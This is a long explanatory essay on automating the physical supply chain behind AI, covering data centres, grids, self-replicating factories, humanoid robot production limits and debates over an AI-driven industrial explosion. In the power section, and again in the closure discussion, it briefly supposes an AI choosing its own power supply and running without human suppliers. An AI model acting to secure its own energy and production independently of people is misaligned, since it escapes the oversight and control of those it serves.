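In a data centre, electricians pull thick, stiff cables through trays and connect them to switchgear, and pipefitters join cooling pipes that must not leak. Much of this happens overhead or behind other equipment, and no two routes are the same. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* examines whether the United States will have enough skilled tradespeople for the work through 2030. Builders can shift some of this work to factories by ordering prefabricated electrical rooms and pipe sections, but crews still have to connect them on site.

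Data centres also depend on a water supply. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that cooling takes millions of gallons of water a day, and that two-thirds of new US centres since 2022 are in areas short of water. The supply chain therefore includes pumping stations, water treatment plants and the people who maintain them.

### Power plants and grids

Robots have begun to install solar panels. Maximo, a machine from the US power company AES, lifts heavy panels and uses cameras to place them on their supports. AES said in 2024 that Maximo could halve the time and cost of installation. The job suits a robot because a solar farm has thousands of identical panels in straight rows. People still unpack the panels, connect the cables and deal with uneven ground.

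Solar is also the easiest source to run without staff, since it needs no fuel and the panels last for decades. It does need batteries at night. At the other extreme, a US nuclear reactor shuts down every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and hundreds of extra workers come in to inspect and repair it. An AI choosing its own power supply would have good reason to prefer solar, even if it cost more.

On the grid, software already balances supply and demand, and switches can isolate a damaged line automatically. When a storm hit Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2012, these switches kept or restored power for about half of the 80,000 affected customers. The others had to wait for crews to repair the lines, which involves removing fallen trees, climbing poles and joining cables, often in bad weather. Replacing a large transformer is harder still, because it can weigh hundreds of tonnes and a new one can take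 years to arrive.

### Transport

Rio Tinto also runs driverless trains. The first delivery, in July 2018, carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore over 280 kilometres while staff monitored it from Perth, more than 1,500 kilometres away. A private railway, like a mine, is a closed system with few surprises.

Public roads are more difficult. In 2025 Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Lee says small delivery robots that drive on pavements also seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate, but haven't. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits have held them back.

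Even if a vehicle drives itself, people usually load it, secure the cargo, refuel it and recover it when it breaks down. On ships, navigation is easier to automate than the engine room. If a fuel pump fails in mid-ocean, the crew has to fix it with the tools and parts on board. Moving data also depends on manual repairs. Undersea cables carry about 99% of international internet traffic, according to Globaia, and when one breaks, a ship's crew has to lift it from the seabed and splice the fibres.

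### Automation by stage

| Stage | Automation today | Human work left | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Driverless trucks work 700 hours a year more than trucks with drivers | Blasting, most digging, tyres, repairs | Every breakdown is different |
| Materials and chemicals | AI ran a distillation column for 35 days | Sampling, seals, periodic overhauls | Opening and resealing hazardous equipment |
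| Chip fabs | Machines move and process the wafers; software has halved some analysis times | Maintenance, parts supply, process recovery | Equipment not built for robots; unwritten knowledge |
| Lithography | Prints 220 wafers an hour | Almost two support engineers per machine; installation | Precise work on large modules; 5,100 suppliers |
| Packaging | Machines place and connect the chips | Materials, tooling, finding defects | Warping and hidden faults |
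| Server assembly | Machines fill circuit boards; new trays have no cables | Racks, hoses, connectors, fault-finding | Flexible parts in tight spaces |
| Data-centre construction | A driverless wheel loader works commercially | Wiring, pipework, final connections | Every route is different |
| Power plants and grids | Robots place solar panels; switches isolate faults | Cabling, overhauls, line and transformer repairs | Heavy outdoor repairs over a wide area |
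| Transport | Driverless trains carry 28,000 tonnes of ore | Loading, refuelling, breakdowns, ship and cable repairs | Repairs far from any workshop |

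## Robots that build robots

Taking over the human work in that supply chain would require millions of robots, and those robots have their own supply chain. If robots could run that supply chain too, each generation of robots could help build a larger generation. How far a production system can get without outside help depends on its closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make.

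Full closure includes all the tools that make the parts as well as the parts themselves, according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*. The tools are easy to forget. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit turned iron ore, coal and limestone into finished cars about a century ago, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this nearly 100% closure. But it was closure for the car. To copy itself, the Rouge would also have had to make its own presses and furnaces. (Freitas and Merkle count Ford's rubber plantations in Brazil too, which in fact never produced much rubber.)

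### Why the last few per cent matter

Suppose a factory on the Moon makes 95% of its own mass and the other 5% comes from Earth. Its growth then has a ceiling:

maximum growth per year = imports per year ÷ (1 − closure)

Suppose the factory starts at 100 tonnes and could double every year, and rockets can deliver up to 100 tonnes a year. It needs 5 tonnes of imports in the first year, 10 in the second and 80 in the fifth. In the sixth year it would need 160 tonnes but gets only 100, so it grows by 2,000 tonnes instead of 3,200. From then on it adds 2,000 tonnes every year. After ten years it weighs 13,200 tonnes, compared with 102,400 if it had kept doubling.

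Raising closure from 95% to 99% makes this ceiling five times as high. It disappears only at 100%.

Percentages by mass can also mislead, because the lightest parts may be the hardest to make. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer Friedman's point that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, so chips are the obvious thing for a lunar factory to import. An AI that had lost its human suppliers couldn't import them, and a robot it built could be 99.9% complete by mass but unable to move without chips.

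### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on whether a machine can build a copy of itself. One objection was that the machine would need a full description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's imaginary machine avoids this by using its description, which is stored on a tape, twice. It first moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, following the tape's instructions to pick out parts and join them into a new machine. It then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself, and gives the copy to the new machine. Von Neumann later proved that self-reproduction is possible for an abstract machine on a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states.

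The weakness of the first version is that the robot's parts are supplied. If they are complex enough, replication becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) point out in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* that a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot would "reproduce" very easily. When a company announces that its robots build robots, they may likewise be doing only simple assembly with complex supplied parts.

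The book reports on a ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1980. Its participants replaced the free parts with lunar soil. In one of their designs, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon. Paving robots melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots dig up more soil for a chemical plant to separate. Other machines cast and cut parts, and robots assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. The seed produces its own mass in new equipment each year. The estimates were rough, with the seed's power demand, for example, ranging from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

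The study's best-known closure figure, 90% to 96%, came from earlier work on specific kinds of space manufacturing that did not involve replication. The participants called the missing 4% to 10% "vitamin parts", with microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Their own calculation, in the chapter section *Feasibility*, covered only chemical elements. For each element *n*, it gives the soil the factory has to process per kilogram of product:

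*R*<sub>n</sub> = *O*<sub>n</sub> ÷ (*E*<sub>n</sub> × *I*<sub>n</sub>)

*O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team put at 93%. Lunar soil in the dark plains is 13.2% iron, so a product that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a product that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg.

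| Elements in the factory | Soil per kg for 100% closure |
|---|---|
| 84, as in US industry | 2,984 kg |
| 28, the main non-fuel materials people use | 1,631 kg |
| 18, as in the simplified lunar design | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for more than 90% closure. The team therefore thought it sensible either to import the last 5% to 10% or to design the machines to do without rare elements. But making the parts takes much more than having the right elements. The design allows about three tonnes for making electronics, while one of ASML's newest lithography machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed.

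*Feasibility* projects an output of about 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years, roughly as much as all human industry produced at the time. This assumes that every unit helps build the next one and that the work divides perfectly, so 1,000 units finish a copy in a thousandth of a year. If each unit instead copies itself once a year, the same table gives 13 million tonnes, about 280 times less.

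The most practical part of the study may be its plan for getting there, in four phases:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy does the same.
2. The robot also assembles other useful products.
3. It receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts, including those of the machines that make parts.
4. It receives only ores and soil.

### The RepRap printer

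RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, did part of the third phase and none of the first. It builds objects from layers of melted plastic. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second machine, which a person then assembled. The printed parts made up about half of the machine's parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Bowyer's team bought the motors, electronics and steel rods.

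RepRap spread widely because people were willing to assemble the printers and buy the parts they couldn't print. The Czech company Prusa, which grew out of the project, has printed parts for its products on several hundred of its own printers. Machines that make only some of their own parts can therefore be commercially useful, but they still need people in order to multiply. *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph on the moon* notes that engineers had yet to build any machine with the self-replicating ability of living things.

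### Who builds humanoids now

The slogan about robots making robots has returned with today's humanoid factories, but it is at least as old as the NASA study. In 1980 FANUC announced a plant where robots would build other robots with only 100 supervisory staff, according to Freitas and Zachary (1981).

Figure's plant in California, BotQ, assembles actuators (the powered joints), hands, batteries and complete robots, and buys most of the individual parts. Figure's *BotQ*, from March 2025, gives two examples of automation. One machine greases the gearboxes more precisely than a person with a grease gun, and a robot picks up, scans and tests battery cells. Redesigning the robot probably saved more work than either, since parts that used to spend over a week on a CNC machine now take under 20 seconds in a mould.

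Figure also said its humanoids would help to build other humanoids that same year, by carrying materials and assembling key components. In April 2026 Figure said BotQ had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and had delivered more than 350. It listed research, data collection, housework and commercial development as uses for them, but did not mention work on BotQ's own lines. Just over 80% of the robots passed their final tests the first time. Somebody had to find out what was wrong with the rest, and that work is hard to automate.

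At UBTech's factory in Liuzhou, which opened on 12 September 2026, the company's own wheeled Cruzr robots unstack boxes, load goods and carry materials, "working with human operators" (Gasgoo, *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes*, 2026). The final assembly area has collaborative arms, rotating workbenches and power-assisted manipulators (曹, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, 2026). A power-assisted manipulator takes the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it, so people evidently still do some of the fitting.

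At UBTECH's humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou, automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners, presumably for each robot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). If each fastener took three seconds and a robot left the line every ten minutes, this work would keep ten stations busy. Conventional machines therefore do much of the repetitive assembly, and the humanoids mostly do logistics.

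A similar plant in Foshan, run by Leju Robotics and an equipment maker, opened in spring 2026 (Qiu 2026, *Automated humanoids production line in place*). Leju also has a pilot line in Shenzhen (Shenzhen Government Online). The last column of the table shows how long each plant would need to run at its stated pace to reach its stated capacity.

| Plant | Stated pace | Stated capacity per year | Hours needed |
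|---|---|---|---|
| BotQ (Figure) | One an hour | Up to 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Liuzhou (UBTech) | One every 10 minutes | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| Foshan (Leju) | One every 30 minutes | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Shenzhen pilot line (Leju) | One every 2 hours | 500 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

A year has only 8,760 hours, so BotQ would have to speed up further. Liuzhou could reach its capacity with one shift a day, but Le Fil Robotique warns that the only evidence for the ten-minute pace is a simulation and a very recent start-up. Demand is also uncertain. CnTechPost's *UBTech partners with Siemens to accelerate mass production of humanoid robots* (2026) reports that UBTech's chief executive was aiming to produce 10,000 units in 2026. The company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year.

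Axol, Almond's two-armed robot, is the most literal case of a robot helping to build itself, because it learned in four days to deburr its own spacers. Physical Intelligence reports that Almond wants Axol eventually to build itself. Almond hasn't published a parts list, so these numbers are guesses, but if Axol has 200 kinds of parts and each needs five operations, from cutting to fitting, then deburring one kind is one operation in 1,000. Something else has to cut the spacers first, and the motors, gearboxes and chips come from elsewhere.

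None of these projects has publicly completed even NASA's first phase, in which a robot does the whole assembly from finished parts.

### How fast people could scale up production

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that factories built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output had doubled every six months since 2022, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots already do inspection and security work, so their ten-month doubling time is a better guide to growth.

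Newer figures fit the fast trend, provided they cover the same kinds of robots. Counterpoint's total of more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 again implies a doubling time of about six months. But UBTech alone reports selling 16,123 in those six months, almost three-quarters of that total. UBTech is probably including small robots that Counterpoint leaves out. Anyone extrapolating from humanoid shipments should check how many of the robots are large enough to do factory work.

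Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs and money were no obstacle. They compare the factor by which annual output grew each year before and after earlier surges in demand.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
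| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, leaving out the highest and lowest ratios. If the surge began at the end of 2027, this range would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. These cases might be too optimistic because wartime governments could order whole industries to convert, but useful robots could also create much stronger demand than there was in any of them.

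Factories are the first constraint. A new one takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, usually 10 to 12, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars in eight months. Converting a car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Based on the Liuzhou plant's stated capacity and size, the same output would take 1,000 such plants totalling 14 square kilometres, which is reasonably close to that estimate.

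The staffing estimate is less reliable. Denain and Rivière suggest 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run the plants, or 8 to 24 hours of labour per robot if each person works 2,000 hours a year. But RoboFab, the Agility factory they use to estimate floor space, plans for 500 staff. At that ratio the industry would need almost 800,000 people, or about 160 hours per robot. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to be more efficient, and evidence from car plants supports this, but the RoboFab-based figure is more than six times their upper estimate.

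### Reducers and other components

Most parts would not hold production back. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for instance. Precision reducers are the tightest limit. For any design, the ceiling is the lowest result of

robots per year = component output per year ÷ number per robot

across all its components. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, in which small gears circle a central one. A typical humanoid uses six, mostly in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, so 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids. Cycloidal reducers, at 2 million a year and four per robot, give the same number.

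| Component | Humanoids per year from current output |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the entire world supply. But they compete with makers of ordinary robot arms, who need about 3.4 million reducers a year at six joints per arm.

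Better hands would lower the limit because they need more reducers. The robot in this calculation has simple hands and 22 reducers, 12 of them strain wave gears, a compact type that fits in wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière think complex hands could triple the number of reducers or more. If the number tripled and all 44 extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of these gears, and the current output of 12 million would be enough for only about 214,000 robots. Replacing worn hands would take still more gears. If a pair lasted ten weeks, in line with Zhang's estimate, and the old gears were scrapped, each working robot would need about 230 replacement gears a year.

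Roller screws turn a motor's rotation into the straight push that some humanoids use to bend their legs. Their supply is the next mechanical limit on building robots, though Denain and Rivière suspect that public data understates how many roller screws the world makes.

Their study doesn't estimate how far the supply of magnets or onboard chips would limit humanoid production, but rough numbers suggest that quantity isn't the main problem with either. If a robot's motors contain 3 kg of rare-earth magnets, the more than 200,000 tonnes the world makes each year would be enough for over 60 million robots. The risk is that about 90% of these magnets come from China, which began requiring export licences for some in 2025. If each robot had one large onboard processor, 10 million robots would use around 100,000 wafers a year, under 1% of what TSMC can process. Chip supply could be a problem for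 robots that depend on data centres. With subgoal images, π0.7 needs at least five H100s, so 10 million robots would need 25 million H100s even if two robots shared each set.

### Can cheaper designs and new suppliers remove the limits?

Limits calculated from current output are bound to rise, because suppliers expand when orders come in. Reducers are made to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres, and their production doesn't require cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

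Designers can also avoid scarce parts. A robot on wheels doesn't need reducers in its thighs, and simple grippers are enough for much of the work in warehouses. Costs should fall as well. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from about $100,000 per humanoid when 10,000 are made a year, and suggests that each doubling of output could cut the cost by 20%, as happened with solar panels. Ten doublings would then bring it to about $11,000. But Todd also cites estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries, which would put the cost after ten doublings anywhere from $60,000 to an implausible $600.

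Allowing for both factories and reducers, Denain and Rivière arrive at these rates for the end of 2030, if the surge in demand starts at the end of 2027:

- 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time
- more than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably simple hands

Even the lowest of these is almost 100 times the output of 2025. The surge depends on robots that can do most manual work, which today's robots can't. The figures are estimates of how fast industry could respond to such robots and can't be used to predict when they will arrive.

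The study also assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything, and mostly sets aside robots that build robots. A robot that works at half a person's speed for 20 hours a day does ten hours of human work in that time. If a humanoid takes 24 hours of labour to assemble, that robot could assemble one about every two and a half days. At RoboFab's 160 hours, it would take 16 days. Once robots could do this job, a shortage of assembly workers would therefore not last long. But the supply of reducers would still limit production, unless robots could also grind the gears and build the grinding machines.

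## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

If robots could also grind their own gears and build the grinding machines, growth would depend on how quickly the whole collection of machines could copy itself. Some researchers think this could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical output doubles every year or so instead of every few decades.

### An economy with one product

Suppose an economy makes only one product, a machine that builds more machines without any workers. Its yearly growth rate is

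*g* = *s* × *y* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that the economy reinvests, *y* is the output per year from each dollar of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. The doubling time is about 0.69 ÷ *g*.

For example, if *y* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, an economy that reinvests everything grows at a rate of 0.7 and doubles in about a year. If it reinvests a fifth, the rate is 0.06 and doubling takes over eleven years.

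Today's rich economies are closer to the second case. According to Binder, the United States consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building far more factories would be pointless without people to staff them, so *y* would fall as machines were added. If robots did the work, each new factory could come with its own workforce, and *y* would stay about the same.

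### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

A real economy needs thousands of products in the right proportions. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

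John von Neumann, who also worked on self-copying machines, showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. It is the largest *g* for which some mix of outputs *x* satisfies

*x* − *Ax* − *Dx* ≥ *gBx*

for every product. Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. *A* gives the materials and services that each dollar of output uses up, and *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment. *B* gives the stock of buildings and machines that each dollar of yearly output requires. The left side is what remains of each product after production and repairs, and the right side is what the economy needs in order to grow at rate *g*.

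A made-up economy with two industries shows why the mix matters. Making a dollar of steel a year requires a dollar's worth of machines. Making a dollar of machines a year requires 50 cents' worth of machines and uses up 50 cents of steel. Machines wear out at 10% a year.

The economy grows fastest when it makes $1 of steel for every $2 of machines. Producing both takes $2 of existing machines, of which 20 cents' worth wears out. Replacing those leaves $1.80 of new machines for expansion, so the growth rate is 0.9. If the economy made $2 of steel instead, half of the steel would be useless. Production would then take $3 of existing machines, and the growth rate would drop to 0.57.

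### Binder's estimate for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to US government tables for 2017, which track 402 industries. In August 2026 he reported that a fully automated economy using the same production methods would double its physical output roughly every year. With construction delays, output would still double in well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, output would double every 20 months.

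He explains his calculations in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses 398 of the industries. The table gives the doubling times implied by his growth rates. Each row adds a cost to those included in the rows above. Emergency use means factories run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance.

| Assumption | Years to double, factories used as now | Years to double, emergency use |
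|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to enter use, buildings 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row roughly halves the growth rate, yet its doubling times are longer than 20 months. The 20-month figure therefore probably leaves out construction delays, and two to three years is a better estimate for an economy with both delays and consumers.

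In such an economy, construction would rise from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4%. Whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters would hardly affect the result, because building more factories doesn't require them.

The calculation assumes that AI can already do all the work that people do, at a competitive cost, but it assumes no other new technology. Binder accepts that current systems are not close to this, and says he has tried and failed to automate his own job. In a later part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months if companies redesigned production around robots. They could do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Because robots would make labour cheap again, companies could also return to some older methods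 that used more workers and less equipment. In US tables going back to 1947, the maximum growth rate has more than halved, because industry has kept replacing workers with costly machines.

### Starting from today's economy

An automated economy would not grow this fast from the first day, because the existing one makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Suppose investors put a share *f* of current output into a new automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The time until this sector is as large as the original economy is

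*t* = (1 ÷ *g*) × ln(1 + *gk* ÷ *f*)

where *k* is the value of the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output. With *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, it takes 4.5 years if *f* is 13%, roughly the share of output that the United States now puts into buildings and equipment. If *f* is just 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less adds only eight years, because the new sector does most of the growing itself.

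Binder's fuller model, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, follows 71 industries and keeps people's consumption from falling. He finds that metal and machinery output could double within months, while electricity and other utilities would be the slowest of the essential industries to grow. With realistic delays and savings, their output would take four to five years to double, and about half as long to double again. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might employ more people during the boom.

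### Can a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Binder argues that robots would be cheap enough for this boom to start. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour and works every hour of the week saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. The table repeats this calculation with less favourable figures, leaving out the cost of electricity and computing. The last two rows use the estimate by Zhang, the hand maker, that a $14,000 hand lasts about ten weeks.

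| Case | Net saving per week | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's robot | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
| 20 hours a day at half a person's speed | $2,100 | 14 weeks |
| The same, but the robot costs $100,000 | $2,100 | 48 weeks |
| One 40-hour shift a week at half speed | $600 | 50 weeks |
| Binder's robot, with two hands replaced every ten weeks | $2,240 | 13 weeks |
| 20 hours a day at half speed, with the same hands | −$700 | Never |

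All but the last of these are still good investments. A robot with cheap grippers would avoid the problem, if grippers could do the job.

In Binder's own series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if factories are used as they are now, although he writes in August that it would make no significant difference. Such a rise is plausible. A $100,000 robot that works at half speed for 20 hours a day costs eight times as much per hour of human-equivalent work as Binder's robot.

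His computing estimate is also optimistic by present standards. He assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 uses at least five such chips when it generates subgoal images. If three robots shared each set of five chips, one server could run about five robots. Even if these robots worked non-stop at human speed, they would replace only about 21 people.

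### AI-directed workers, robot factories and nanotechnology

In a 2025 study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical output to grow quickly even before robots can do everything. They describe three stages.

In their first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them as they work, coordinate large projects and redesign factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

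- about 2 for workers who become as productive as today's best
- about 3 for companies that become as well run as today's best
- about 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs

The product is 12, which they round down to about 10. They think output could rise about tenfold within a few years. But the factors overlap, since the best companies are productive partly because they employ the best workers. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would also need more materials and often more machines. A tenfold gain is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast. Even a twofold gain would matter, because it would require no progress in robot hands.

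In the second stage, AI-directed robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar start with humanoids that copy themselves without human help and have to build their factories from scratch, then argue that the real process would be faster because people would help and investors could convert existing factories. As a check, they note that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. They estimate the robots' initial doubling time at about a year in one place and a few years in another. They say the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

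Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in the number of robots to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper. Based on other industries, they guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three, and the robots first double in a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. Growth could not keep accelerating like this forever, so Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit. They suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days.

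Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on a very small scale. Small objects are quicker to make, as bacteria show. This stage is much more speculative because nobody has built such a system. Davidson and Hadshar call the whole study a rough note, and warn that factories or other equipment might not get cheaper as fast as robots do.

### Why many economists expect slower growth

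US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and the internet. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, expects AI to change this slowly because a product depends on many tasks, and the hardest ones to improve, which he calls weak links, hold back the rest (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

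The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If AI made a share *a* of all inputs unlimited and free, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 − *a*)<sup>−*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>

for any *σ* below 1. In one illustration, Jones supposes that AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of all inputs, and finds that GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives the same answer with *σ* = 0.2.

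| Share of inputs that become unlimited | Output multiplied by, if *σ* = 0.2 | Output multiplied by, if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.005 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 |

Most of the gain in growth comes at the very end of automation. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automation of "the vast majority of the weak links".

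*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts this idea into a model of the whole economy. Machines have been getting better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so growth comes mainly from handing more tasks to machines. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. An earlier version of the paper also considers a case where people always have to do a few tasks, and growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve at them.

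Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in the past. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an essay on the paper, adds that little in the model is specific to AI and that its main parts would have been familiar ten years ago. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that growth will be less constrained. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects automation to come sooner and raise growth to at least 30%.

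The formula above leaves out Binder's reply that people whose jobs machines took over could move to the tasks still done by humans. But they would have to learn the work. A former accountant could soon load boxes, but would need years of training to maintain a chip-etching machine.

The two sides disagree partly because economists usually forecast GDP, while Binder forecasts physical output. If people spent most of their money on human services, GDP could grow slowly while the number of factories doubled every year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also becomes explosive once machines do everything. Binder therefore describes the standard forecast of slow growth as a prediction that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that this prediction may be right.

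The historical argument against explosive growth has a similar weakness, because no earlier transformative technology could replace workers in general. The more sceptical speaker in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* points out that those technologies did not cause explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base their case for growth about ten times as fast as today's largely on AI's ability to replace workers in general, because companies could expand an AI workforce quickly but a human one only slowly. The Gradient's sceptical essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* accepts that the economics of growth does not rule out such an explosion.

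A coherent model can still be badly wrong about when growth will speed up. The podcast episode *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics* discusses a growth model from Epoch AI whose default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, compared with a normal rate of around 3%.

### Slow adoption and slow construction

Companies often take years to adopt a technology that works. Binder argues that this would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. This is weaker evidence that robots will spread quickly, because they have to be manufactured and installed.

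His reply works for a delay that happens once. A delay that recurs with every new factory slows growth permanently. If new equipment takes *τ* years to start producing, the one-product economy grows at the rate that satisfies

*g* = *r* × e<sup>−*gτ*</sup>

where *r* is its growth rate without delays. With *r* = 0.7, a delay of half a year lengthens the doubling time from 1 year to 1.3, and a delay of two years lengthens it to 2. With a two-year delay, even machines that allowed *r* to be four times as high would only bring the doubling time back to a year.

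Most factories now take one to two years to build. Binder assumes that robot crews working day and night could finish one in three to six months, and points to Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days. The effective delay is about half the construction time, since builders use the materials gradually. This seems reasonable for an ordinary factory, but an advanced chip fab also needs a long period of adjustment before it produces good chips.

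### Metals, energy and chips

Robots can't create new ore deposits. Miners have used up the richest copper ores, and the average grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, although the cables would be thicker.

Dysprosium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant motor magnets, is harder to replace. Miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much other material to get it, and motors without rare earths perform worse. Binder guesses that an economy ten times as large would need seven times as much mining equipment per tonne. None of this slows growth in his model much, because metal mining is a small part of output.

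Energy matters more, because growing the economy to four times its present size would use up most of the remaining oil. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, at the prices expected for 2030, the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not enough for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the doubling time for a solar-powered economy would be longer than 1.5 years.

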